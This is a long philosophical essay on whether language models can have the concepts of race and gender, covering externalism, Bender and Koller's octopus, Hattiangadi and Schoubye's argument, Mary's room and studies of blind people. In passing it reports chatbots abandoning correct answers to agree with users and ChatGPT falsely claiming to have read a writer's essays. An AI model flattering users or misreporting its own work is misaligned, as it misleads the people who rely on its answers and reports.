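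The inference is weaker for race than for rashes. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their argument to subjects on which the training stressed accuracy, and rewarding a model for correct mathematics doesn't give it an internal state whose function is to track race. When people compare two answers about race to train a model, they may prefer the truer one or the one that sounds more acceptable. If they mostly choose the one that sounds more acceptable, the training again selects for a feature of language. The case would be stronger if the model were trained on questions about race with checkable answers, such as whom a segregation law covered.

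In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states are about the world but do not match human concepts. An internal state that helps a model predict text might track some mixture of ancestry, income and dialect that people have no word for. Such a model could meet Butlin's first condition without having the concept of race, and whether it deferred to human usage would then matter a great deal.

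*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* rejects any appeal to training history. It argues that an AI system's purpose depends on what people design, deploy or use it to do, and that a part of the system has a function if it contributes to that purpose, even if nobody knows it does. For example, Roman builders wanted concrete that would survive seawater, so on this account the minerals that made it durable had a function, even though the builders knew nothing about them. Even GPT-3 could then represent skin if a clinic used it to answer questions about rashes.

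This proposal seems to have an odd consequence for hiring. If an employer uses a model to find the best-qualified applicant, an internal state that carries information about race contributes nothing to that purpose, so it would not have the function of representing race, even if it caused the model to reject Lakisha. It would have that function if the employer used the same model to look for discrimination. A defender could accept this, but the proposal would then do a poor job of explaining what went wrong in Lakisha's case.

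### Whether a model's words refer

It is easier to argue that a model's words refer to things than that the model has concepts of them. Mandelkern and Linzen consider the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", which is false because Kurt Gödel proved it. Ants that happened to trace these words in sand would have said nothing. But if a student named Luke read one false sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano and then texted these words to a friend, he would have said something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. On the account that the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous, Luke refers to Peano because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model that learned from the same sentence picked up the name from the same people, so on this account its use of the name refers to Peano too.

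Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community as Luke does. They allow that speakers may need at least an implicit intention to use a word as others do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* treats this requirement as a reason to deny that a model's words refer. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that even people do not need such intentions to use a word. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat" has used the word "bat" without intending to. They think what matters is which word the speaker's language system selected and where that word came from, and that the same kind of account can cover chatbots.

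The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever want to change the theory instead. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they ask what could make the output of SmartCredit, an imaginary program that assesses loan applicants, be about credit risk. They think externalism is broadly right but that philosophers modeled it too closely on human beings. For example, Kripke requires a person who learns a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Cappelen and Dever would look for a more general relation, of which this intention is the human version. According to Stone and Stojnić, Cappelen and Dever's later "Whole Hog Thesis" is that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what an intention to communicate would be in such a system.

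Even if a model's words refer, the model may not have the concepts they express. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the words refer and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. For example, the words "Black or African American" on a printed form refer to people, but the form has no concepts. To have the concepts, a model would also need to meet something like Butlin's conditions on function and recombination.

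### Whose usage counts

Deference works well for beeches because botanists agree about what a beech is. There are no such experts on race. A geneticist, a census official, a historian of segregation and a member of the racial group in question might each correct a speaker differently, and philosophers who study race disagree about whether races exist.

The problem gets worse when a second community uses the word differently, as in Burge's example. If "Black" picks out different people in Brazil and the United States, Burge's reasoning suggests that speakers in the two countries have different concepts, and a model learns from both. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities, and that it may be indeterminate what its words refer to. They add, fairly, that the same is true of people on a smaller scale. But a person who grew up in Brazil can usually fall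 back on one community's usage, and a model has no home community. Perhaps the conversation could determine which concept a model uses, so that it uses the Brazilian one when discussing Brazil, as an immigrant might.

Butlin's criterion for deference also has a problem. He requires a system to adjust its usage to that of experts, but in his example the person who corrects the chatbot about tattoos is just a user. Stone and Stojnić cite research in which many chatbots abandoned correct answers when a user challenged them, and repeated users' misconceptions. A model that agrees with one user that races are biological types, and with the next that societies invented them, is following whichever user it is talking to. Burge's patient gave way to his doctor, and presumably would not have given way to a stranger. Accepting correction seems to count as deference only if the speaker gives some people's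 corrections more weight than others'.

Developers partly decide which speakers a model defers to. When workers pick the better of two answers about race, or a company writes principles for a model to follow, they help decide whose corrections shape how the model uses words like "race". If externalism applies to models, alignment training might therefore affect which concept of race a model has, as well as what it says about race.

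For gender, many people would want a model to defer to each person about that person's own gender. This rule would determine whom the model calls a woman but not what being a woman consists in, and people who agree on the rule can still disagree about that.

### What people profess and what they practise

Even a single community may not have a single concept. Haslanger distinguishes the manifest concept, which people take themselves to be using, from the operative concept, which fits how they actually sort cases. A school might say that a parent is a child's mother or father, yet treat whoever looks after the child as a parent when it sends letters home. Similarly, people may say that race is a matter of ancestry but in practice go by skin colour, accent and name.

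In a model's training text, dictionaries and statutes tend to state the manifest concept, while novels and news reports show people applying the operative one. A model that deferred to people's definitions might therefore end up with a different concept from a model that deferred to how they apply the word. Putnam's appeal to experts supports deferring to definitions, at least if the experts are those who write them, while the theory that a concept refers to what it tracks supports deferring to how people apply the word.

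Haslanger thinks we can also ask which concept we ought to have. Her "ameliorative" approach is to ask what legitimate purpose sorting people by race or gender might serve, and then to develop concepts suited to it. Her own purpose is to describe unjust social systems so that people can undermine them. On her definition, women are roughly the people whom a society subordinates because of real or imagined bodily features that it takes as signs of a female role in reproduction. If she is right that ordinary concepts serve this purpose poorly, a model could defer perfectly to ordinary speakers and still have the wrong concept for detecting injustice.

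Antony (2024), in *Politics, Words, and Concepts*, shares much of Haslanger's politics but thinks nobody can revise a concept in this way. On her view, concepts are the basic parts of thought and come before words. What a concept refers to is already settled, even if the thinker doesn't know what settles it. People had the concept of water, for example, long before they knew about H₂O. To change what her concept of a woman refers to, a thinker would have to intend it to refer to something else, and she would need the old concept to form that intention. She could only add a new concept alongside the old one.

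Antony also doubts that the new concept would be very useful. If "woman" meant someone in a subordinate position relative to men, "women are subordinated" would be as uninformative as "bachelors are unmarried", when it ought to be a discovery about society. She thinks activists should try to change people's beliefs and the law. Legislatures have been able to change the legal meanings of "marriage" and "rape" because people control what words refer to, even though they do not control their concepts.

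This is a serious objection, but Haslanger could answer that her proposal concerns which concept a word should express, and Antony agrees that words can change. The difference between revising a word and revising a concept may also matter less for a model, because a text-trained model that borrows its concepts gets them through words, whereas people, on Antony's account, have concepts before they have language. If enough of the people who write the model's training text or rate its answers came to use "woman" in Haslanger's sense, its concept could change too, on the externalist view.

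Antony's view also suggests whom a model should defer to. She holds that people who disagree about whether women are a biological or a social group disagree about a fact, much as people once disagreed about whether whales are fish. Both sides would then share one concept, and a model could borrow it from either. But this requires a fact about what their concept already refers to, and Antony admits that she cannot explain what connects a concept to the things it refers to. Where usage is divided, as it seems to be between Brazil and the United States, a model that defers to everyone picks up both usages. An employer who wants the model to check for racial discrimination in both countries would have to specify how each country classifies people by race.

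## The view that models trained on text lack the concepts

A model can borrow a concept from human speakers only if something in the model could count as a concept. Sceptics deny that training on text produces anything that could. Their best-known argument is a thought experiment about an octopus.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), distinguish form from meaning. Form is whatever an observer can record of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation

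*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*,

a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to get across. To understand an expression is to work out *i* from *e*. What speakers get across concerns something outside language, such as a window they want someone to open. A model that learns only to predict text sees the *e* of each pair and never the *i*, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn which goes with which.

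In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict how the second islander will answer the first. Then it cuts the cable and answers in her place, and it handles small talk well. When the first islander describes a catapult she has invented for coconuts and asks for comments, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" It has never seen a coconut and could not pick one out from a row of objects, but it has seen how the second islander responds to such news. The inventor is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

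In 2019 Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the bear question, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, so Bender and Koller underestimated how much a system could do with form alone. They had argued that an octopus without access to meaning would need to memorise infinitely many replies, because people keep finding new things to say. Large models instead handle new requests by generalising. But the principle could still be right even though the prediction failed. A good answer about coconuts does not prove that the system giving it could recognise a coconut, and a system might have read everything Americans have written about race without being able to tell which people in a crowd Americans would class as Black.

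A second example in the same paper matters more for race. Suppose a model trains on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never sees a program run. If someone asks it to run one, it has no basis for an answer. Bender and Koller concede that some of that code consists of unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input, and that a learner equipped to recognise these could get part of the meaning from them.

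Writing about race contains something similar. People rarely produce a document when they apply the word "coconut" to a thing, but officials often do when they class a person by race, for example a census entry, a court ruling on someone's ancestry or a refusal of a marriage licence. If the record also describes the person, a model can learn from both the description and the classification. Models may therefore be able to learn more about race than about coconuts from text, though only about recorded cases.

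### How much depends on seeing only text

Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict form. They accept that a system might learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from pairs of sentences that people have labelled by how they relate. The argument therefore applies in full only to base models trained on text alone. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call it fragile for this reason. Many current models process a picture of a cat and the word "cat" in one shared space, so the argument would not apply to them even if it were right about text-only models.

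Models that act get another kind of feedback. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that deletes a file and then cannot open it, which gives the model information about what "delete" means. But this feedback mostly reaches the model as more text, and it changes the weights only if developers later train on it. The book identifies no test of whether acting changes a model's concepts.

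Photographs would probably teach a model less about race than about objects such as coconuts. A model could learn from captions which faces Americans tend to call Black, but a face does not show how a landlord or a police officer treats that person. Bender and Koller also doubt that children can learn language just by looking. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers did not learn a word when the person who said it was behind a screen. Children seem to need someone who is attending to the same thing they are. If so, adding pictures would address only part of the original objection.

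Goldstein and Levinstein offer another reply, on behalf of models trained only on text. They point out that cats cause people to write about cats, so a causal chain, though a long one, runs from cats to a model's activations. They add that a capable system can form hypotheses about what produced the text it processes, as scientists do about things too small to see.

Some evidence suggests that a system could quite easily connect what it learns from text to new inputs. Researchers gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, the names and numerical codes of a few shades of red, and it could then name shades of blue. In a similar test with directions on a grid, GPT-3 succeeded when the researchers rotated the whole layout but, as *Agentic Large Language Models* reports, failed when they scrambled it. It apparently relied on how the directions relate to one another. An octopus that had learned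 such relations might need to see only a few of the islanders' possessions to work out which was the coconut. However, the codes and grids were text, so neither test shows that a model could recognise a colour by sight.

The octopus argument gives no special reason to deny models the concepts of race and gender. Bender and Koller count bank accounts and computer file systems among the things outside language that words can be about, so by their argument a text-only model would lack the meaning of "overdraft" as well as that of "woman". It would also lack the meaning of "prime number", although people do not learn what a prime number is by perceiving one. A defender can fairly reply that people learn such words through simpler ones they have already connected to the world, but this gives no more reason to deny models the concept of race than the concept of law.

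### Bats, boots and women

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that a sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has certain intentions, and that models lack them. Most of this argument would still apply if models could see.

Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she sees the animal, but everyone around her can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to still judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention helped determine what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had no reason to guess it. Pronouns work in a similar way. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. If the sentence is produced without any intention,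 nothing makes one reading the right one.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to every word. A string of letters means nothing by itself, and infinitely many possible languages could use it. Even among real varieties of English, "boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean the storage space of a car in Britain, so the speaker's intention has to settle which conventions apply. Similarly, British speakers often use "Asian" for people of South Asian descent, while Americans often use it for people of East Asian descent. The problem also arises within a single country, because "woman" can refer to sex or to gender. On this argument, if a model reports that two of five shortlisted applicants are women, there is no fact about whether it has reported their sex or their gender.

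This argument seems to apply to people too. A manager who says that two of the applicants are women has probably never chosen between the senses of "woman", yet it would be odd to conclude that she has said nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that her sentence is indeterminate between two related meanings, whereas the model's sentence has no meaning at all. But their argument would then depend on their second premise, that models lack the relevant intentions altogether.

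The intentions need not be conscious. Sita implicitly intends to talk about an animal if a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that nothing in a model plays this role. The tokens a model processes often mean nothing on their own. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the network indicates that its numbers stand for words. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so any intentions it had would be about tokens.

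They also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. This is true only of the list the model starts with. Later layers revise it, so "bat" in a sentence about cricket can end up with different numbers from "bat" in a sentence about caves. If that difference also affects what the model writes next, the model has something rather like Sita's implicit intention. The mistake removes one of the clearer reasons for the argument's second premise, though it does not refute the argument.

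### Whether borrowing a word takes an intention

A social externalist would answer that a model does not have to settle what "bat" or "Black" means, because it uses the words as its community does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Kripke's requirement that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" from others and decides to give it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

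The intention can be implicit here too. Luke, the student who texted a friend about Peano, could defer to the writer he had read without thinking about that writer. Reading the sentence gave him a concept of Peano, which then guided his use of the name. If he later named an aardvark "Peano" as well, he would need a second concept to guide that use. Mandelkern and Linzen see no clear argument that models cannot have such a slight intention. So the disagreement is partly about what happens inside a model, and the history of the model's words cannot settle it.

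Hattiangadi and Schoubye also consider a theory from Cappelen and Dever that needs no intentions. On this theory, a name used by a system refers to the main source of the information the system associates with that name. If most of a model's training text about "Muhammad" concerns a famous boxer, the name will refer to the boxer even when the model outputs another Muhammad's credit score. Likewise, if a hiring model outputs "Lakisha lacks experience", the name could refer to someone other than the applicant. The obvious repair is to let the application help determine whom the name refers to, but the theory would then need more than the main source of the training text.

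Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that people can learn a lot from a model's outputs even if those outputs are meaningless, because readers pretend a competent speaker produced the words. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, nothing determines what "bat" means in the answer. The reader takes it to mean the animal because that interpretation is relevant to her question and likely to teach her something true. The two philosophers call the result ersatz meaning. In the same way, an employer could learn from a model that a job advertisement is likely to put women off.

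Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably don't intend to communicate, but they think meaning requires much less. They describe a doctor who points at a hospital room and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." Two patients have swapped rooms and the doctor's watch has stopped, so his words refer to the wrong patient and the wrong time. A nurse who acts on them can fairly say that she followed his instructions. The example shows that what someone's words mean can differ from what he had in mind, but it doesn't quite show that words can have meaning with no intention behind them, since the doctor did intend to give an instruction in English.

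A better argument starts from how people criticize what models produce. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 whether it was really reading her essays, it replied that it was reading "every word", but it had not retrieved the essays. Stone and Stojnić observe that we can call the reply false only if it says something. Similarly, people who object that a model has described Black applicants in demeaning terms are objecting to what the description says. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could recast the objection as being about how readers will predictably take the words. An applicant who lost a job because of the description would be just as badly off on this view, so it does not excuse anyone who deploys the model.

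Their conclusion is also completely general, and they apply it even to "and", the word that seemed best suited to a theory of meaning as conceptual role. A model might follow the rules for "and", inferring "A and B" from A together with B, and each of them from the pair. But an electrical circuit can have the same structure, with current flowing out only when it flows in through both inputs. They hold that this structure amounts to the concept of conjunction only if the items it connects are claims, and that a model makes no claims. On this view, a correct proof written by a model would be a meaningless string that a mathematician could read as a proof. Anyone who uses this argument to deny that models grasp race should also be prepared to deny that they grasp number, law and logic.

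### Representation without intentions

A model might have concepts even if its sentences mean nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein compare such a model to someone who knows no French and recites French sentences by their sound. Her sentences may or may not mean anything, but she has plenty of beliefs either way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny not only that models' sentences have meaning but also that models can acquire concepts from their training data, so evidence about models' internal states is relevant to their view.

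Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation of something. Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from the competing theories and argue that language models meet them all:

- The state carries information about the thing.
- It helps to cause what the system does.
- It figures in recognisable patterns of reasoning.
- The relations among such states mirror the relations among the things.
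- A process of selection has shaped the state, as evolution shaped the states of animals.

Much of their evidence comes from a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. A separate program read the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of only 1.7%, and the model played equally well after openings that were left out of its training. They count training as selection because it keeps the weights that reduce errors.

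The finding most relevant to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is that the same internal features in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. Separate parts of the model handled the final step of putting the concept into a particular language. It is hard to see how this could happen if the model stored only facts about which tokens follow which, since the tokens in the three languages are mostly different.

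The evidence is mixed. Models that learn "A is B" in training often fail to answer questions that require "B is A". *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes this to how training stores facts, because models easily reverse facts given in the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that some of the conditions come in degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly. They leave open whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions, mainly because small changes in a prompt can change a model's behaviour so much. They therefore have not refuted the claim that models lack the intentions needed for meaning, but they make a good case that a model can represent things whether or not it intends anything.

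Their examples are mostly squares on a board, colours, and places. The closest they come to gender is a well-known piece of arithmetic with the lists of numbers that stand for words:

king − man + woman ≈ queen.

The difference between "man" and "woman" is similar to the difference between "king" and "queen". This regularity is real and meets the condition about structure, but a system could have it without being able to think about women as women. To show that models have the concepts of race and gender, we need evidence about those categories in particular.

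### Concepts as an interface

A different argument starts from what concepts do in human thinking. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) describes a concept as a mental label that a thinker can combine freely with other labels to form new thoughts. The label also gives her access to what she has stored about the thing it stands for, much of it in special-purpose systems, such as those for perception, movement, navigation, valuing outcomes and anticipating how other people will react. He calls concepts "plug-and-play" devices because they connect reasoning in general terms to all these systems. The systems then help build a model of a situation, which the thinker can inspect as a whole.

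Fisher, in *Distinctively Human*, illustrates the account with lavender. A person can reason that lavender is a purple plant, and so that some plants are purple. To decide whether to plant it by her front door, she can also picture it there, imagine the sound of the bees and notice how she feels. She can draw a conclusion without first putting any of this into sentences. Fisher argues that language models fail the test of plug-and-playability, and so lack genuine concepts. They cannot see, smell or pick lavender, so they cannot simulate doing so, and they seem to have no long-term memory for storing facts about it.

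People use the concept of race in both ways too. A manager considering whether to ask Lakisha about her hairstyle might infer from company policy that he should not. He might also picture the interview, imagine her expression and feel embarrassed before he has thought of any principle. A text-only model could explain well why the question is offensive, but only by drawing on what people have written about such questions.

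Fisher's point about long-term knowledge is weaker than her point about the lack of senses and feelings. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats a model's weights as its store of long-term knowledge, and the software around a model can add notes and records for it to consult. Even for senses and feelings, it is unclear what would count as having a special-purpose system. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea replies to Fisher by asking whether a model that has learned from text how similar colours are to one another might thereby have a system for simulating colours.

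Shea does not conclude that models lack concepts. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term with more than one possible definition. A demanding definition would require everything in his account of human thought, while a looser one would require only the ability to combine representations freely and could include young children and some computer systems. He cares more about being clear which abilities one means and what they explain. On either definition, he thinks, people differ deeply from current chatbots, because chatbots do not think in the hybrid way he describes in people. Pictures, video and robot bodies may narrow the gap, though he suspects that combining the different kinds of information into one connected picture of a situation could be the hard part.

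A text-only model would fail the test for number and law as well as for race and gender. People's concepts of numbers, for example, can draw on a perceptual sense of how many things are in front of them. But a model would miss more in some cases than in others. An adult's concept of a prime number or a contract consists largely of things she could write down, while her concepts of race and gender also draw on faces and voices, and on her feelings and expectations about how people will behave. If Shea is right about human concepts, a model's versions of race and gender, like its version of lavender, are probably further from ours than its version of contract law is.

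### Unequal treatment without concepts

Even if the sceptics are right, a model without concepts could treat people unequally, as the filter that rejects applications by name does. People can also disadvantage a group without deliberating about it. Shea notes that the special-purpose systems of the human mind can have biased or prejudicial values built in, which work automatically and may conflict with the values a person holds on reflection. Thinking a decision through with concepts gives them a chance to notice the conflict. A model without concepts could have the bias but lack this way of noticing it, so employers have more reason to check a model's decisions if the sceptics are right.

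The basic check, Gao and colleagues' name-swapping test, does not depend on whether language models have the concepts of race and gender. It would work equally well on a person, a language model or the filter.

The dispute matters more when an employer relies on a model's description of itself. Suppose the model rejects Lakisha and adds that it did not take her race into account. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the model has asserted nothing, so the employer cannot treat the sentence as testimony. Someone who thinks the sentence is meaningful should not simply trust it either, because a meaningful sentence can be false, as ChatGPT's claim to have read Guinzburg's essays was.

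Whether a model grasps the concept of race also affects how much an employer can infer from a successful test. Suppose an employer instructs a model to ignore race, and it then treats applicants named Emily and Lakisha alike. If the model grasps what race is, the employer has some reason to hope that it will also disregard a degree from a historically Black college or membership in a Black professional association. If it has only learned to respond differently to certain names, the employer has much less reason to hope so and would need to test those cues separately.

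## What lived experience adds to a concept

A person can read everything written about racial discrimination without experiencing any, and a language model is always in that position. If having the concept of race requires first-hand experience, no amount of reading will give a model the concept. Philosophers have mostly approached the general question of whether some concepts require first-hand experience through an example about colour.

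### Mary and the colour red

In a thought experiment from the 1980s, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in the eyes and brain of someone looking at a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees one. Jackson thought she would obviously learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

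Many philosophers who reject this conclusion agree that Mary learns something. They usually say she gains a new concept of something she already knew about. Someone who knows that Mark Twain was a writer can still learn that Samuel Clemens was a writer, though the same fact makes both beliefs true. Similarly, Mary had one concept of red from her books, and seeing the tomato gives her another. Philosophers call the second a phenomenal concept, which is a concept of an experience, or of a quality met in experience, that people can normally have only after having the experience themselves. Some of Jackson's allies also use such concepts. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, Chalmers (2004) uses them to explain what Mary learns and defends Jackson's argument as basically sound.

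The idea is much older than Mary. *Aligning sensations* quotes a 1690 passage in which John Locke describes a blind man who boasted that he finally understood what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

In *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, Ball (2009) applies Burge's reasoning about the arthritis patient to Mary, who has never seen red. She can read what other people write about red and accept their corrections, so she can have their concept by deferring to them. Her conception of red is poor because she has no memories or mental images of red things, but she can still have the concept, just as Putnam could think about beeches without being able to tell one from an elm.

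Ball supports this with what Mary might say afterwards: "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know." She seems to know what she used to wonder about, so she must have been able to think about it in the room. And if the tomato had given her a new concept, it would also have given her many new beliefs, such as that what it is like to see red is not a number. But that would hardly surprise her, which suggests she already believed it.

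One could object that Mary had only a borrowed or partial grasp of the concept, whereas people who have seen red grasp it fully. Ball replies that testimony can normally fill the gaps in a partial grasp. Once the doctor told his patient that arthritis affects only the joints, the patient could know it. Nobody can tell Mary what red looks like, so her ignorance would have to be of a very unusual kind. Ball adds that even a Mary with nobody to defer to could work out which brain state goes with seeing red and introduce a word for what it is like to be in that state.

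Other philosophers have answered that Mary has the concept in her room but has not mastered it. Ball, in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, rejects this too. Deigan, in *Having a Concept Has a Cost*, thinks it is unfair to Mary, who knows more about red than almost anyone. He compares her to the jazz guitarist Django Reinhardt, who lost the use of two fingers in a fire and learned a new technique for the other two. Reinhardt could play the guitar before and after the fire, but in different ways. Likewise, on Deigan's view, Mary had the concept of red all along and has it in a new way after she sees red. If we call this new way a more specific concept, then she has gained a concept after all. Deigan and Ball therefore agree on the point that matters most for a model, which is that Mary could already think about red in her room.

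### Whether race and gender are like red

Phenomenal concepts, if there are any, are concepts of experiences and their qualities. Haslanger defines race by social position, and others define it by culture, ancestry or visible traits. None of the main accounts defines a race by how it feels to belong to it. So someone who believes in phenomenal concepts could deny that a model has the concept of what it is like to be followed around a store, but still accept that it has the concept of race.

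Gender is less clear-cut. If "woman" refers to a biological sex or a social position, the same reasoning applies. But some people use the word for an inner sense of being a woman, which might be an experience in the relevant sense. A believer in phenomenal concepts would then have to say that people without that inner sense lack one concept of a woman. Ball would say they can acquire it from others, as people seem to do when they accept a friend's account of her gender without sharing the feeling she describes.

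People do not have to belong to a group to have the concept of it. If they did, no man could have the concept of a woman, and a white manager could not reject an applicant named Lakisha for being Black, because he could not think of her as Black. A Black woman who complained that white men got all the promotions would not understand her own complaint, because she would lack the concept of a white man.

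It also seems too strong to require that a thinker have lived among people whom others class in this way, although that requirement is more plausible. A historian of ancient Rome can have the concept of a freedman, a former slave with some but not all of the rights of a freeborn citizen, though nobody alive has met one. But the historian grew up in a society that sorts people, and has been sorted herself. She can work out what a freedman's position was like partly by extending what she knows from her own life, and a model has no such life to draw on. If this matters, it probably affects how well a model can imagine the effects of a social category more than whether it can think about the category at all.

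### What members of a group know better

According to standpoint theory, what people can know depends partly on their social position, and members of subordinated groups are often better placed to understand how their society works. Feminist philosophers, including Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding, developed the theory from Marx's ideas about workers. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gave the example of Black women who worked as servants in white households. They saw things about white families that other outsiders never saw and that the families themselves had little reason to notice. Standpoint theorists usually add that members of a group achieve a standpoint only by thinking critically about their position, often with others who share it.

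Part of this advantage is evidence. A woman whose colleagues have interrupted her in hundreds of meetings has observed something that most of them probably have not. If she writes about it, other people and language models can learn from her account. Members of a group may also have a stronger motive to notice. A driver the police often stop has more reason to study how officers behave than a driver they never stop.

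Skill is harder to pass on. A Black shopper may be able to tell from a glance, or from how closely a shop assistant stands, whether the assistant is suspicious or merely attentive, yet be unable to explain how she can tell. A model can learn from text that people have this skill without acquiring it.

Sometimes members of a group also create a concept. In the 1970s, a group of women in Ithaca, New York, found that many of them had put up with unwanted sexual advances at work, and they began to call this "sexual harassment". The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the case to show that people can suffer a wrong before their society has a concept for it. Once the women had named the wrong, men and judges could learn the concept from them. Experience may therefore be needed to form a concept but not to learn it later. A model trained only on text from before the 1970s might well lack the concept,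 but current models have decades of writing about it to learn from.

Some people go further and say that racial groups live in different conceptual worlds. Anderson (2024), in *Racial Realities*, discusses this idea in connection with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union between James Baldwin and William F. Buckley Jr. on whether the American dream was "at the expense of the American Negro". In the strongest version of the idea, which Anderson takes from Thomas Kuhn's work on scientific revolutions, one side's words have no equivalents in the other's language. Anderson objects that the two sides could not then disagree, since disagreement needs some shared understanding, and that neither could make demands of justice that the other would recognise.

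Anderson explains differences in interpretation through communities of practice, groups of people who develop shared ways of talking and valuing by doing things together. He does not think these differences reduce to racial identity. He also discusses the Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who held that a language can be both a means of communication and a carrier of culture. English is both for the British, but for Swedes and Danes it is only a means of communication. A language model fits neither description, because it learned English from text full of the culture that English carries but never took part in the repeated activities from which, on Ngũgĩ's account, a people's values grow.

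### What people blind from birth know about colour

Studies of people blind from birth can test how much someone can learn about colour without seeing it. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared blind and sighted adults in studies published in 2019 and 2021. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one of these studies all the sighted participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, but only half of the blind participants did.

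The two groups agreed much more closely about how colour works. Both thought that two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars, because a stop sign's colour matters to its function. Barratt reports in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest* that blind participants also made such inferences about completely new objects, much as sighted people did.

Hauptman and colleagues ran a further test with 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4. They asked how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. The average blind participant's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group (1 is perfect agreement). A second sighted group reached 0.72, and GPT-4 correlated at about 0.5 with both blind and sighted people. Blind participants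 often reasoned from an object's purpose. One said that fairy-tale books are for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention". GPT-4's explanation for the book was similar, but its explanation for the manual included the phrase "Most I've seen", as though it had seen manuals.

Hauptman and colleagues describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but other researchers report that GPT-4 also learned from images, so its results may not show what text alone can teach. The results for blind people are clearer. They can evidently think about colour, explain it and draw new conclusions about it without having seen it. But their knowledge has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them.

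The legal scholar Osagie Obasogie interviewed people who had been blind from birth and found that, like sighted people, they thought of race mainly in terms of visible features such as skin colour. They had learned this from the people around them. This is good evidence that a person can have the concept of race without seeing it. But the interviewees had families and neighbours, and other people had classed them by race all their lives. A language model would have to learn the concept without any social life.

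### How closely models match people

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of human concepts language models capture. They asked two OpenAI models and two Google models to rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had used in two large surveys. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is, six covered the senses, and five covered actions with different parts of the body.

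Xu, Peng and colleagues then tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They compared four models with people on every scale. In 16 of the 28 comparisons for the first kind of scale, they found no evidence that the model agreed less, but this was true of only 4 of the 24 for the senses and 2 of the 20 for bodily action. GPT-4 did best, with no evidence of lower agreement on any of the seven scales of the first kind.

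One of those seven scales was gender, which measured how strongly a word's meaning is associated with male or female behaviour. There was no scale for race. GPT-4's gender ratings matched individual people's ratings almost exactly as well as those matched one another, while the two Google models did considerably worse. The result shows that a model can learn which words people regard as masculine or feminine. These associations are part of a society's conception of gender and include stereotypes, so a model could do well on this scale without having learned anything about how gender affects people's lives.

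The models that had also learned from images came closer to people's ratings mainly on scales connected with sight. People rated gender among the scales least connected with sight, so images are unlikely to help much there. However, the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of images.

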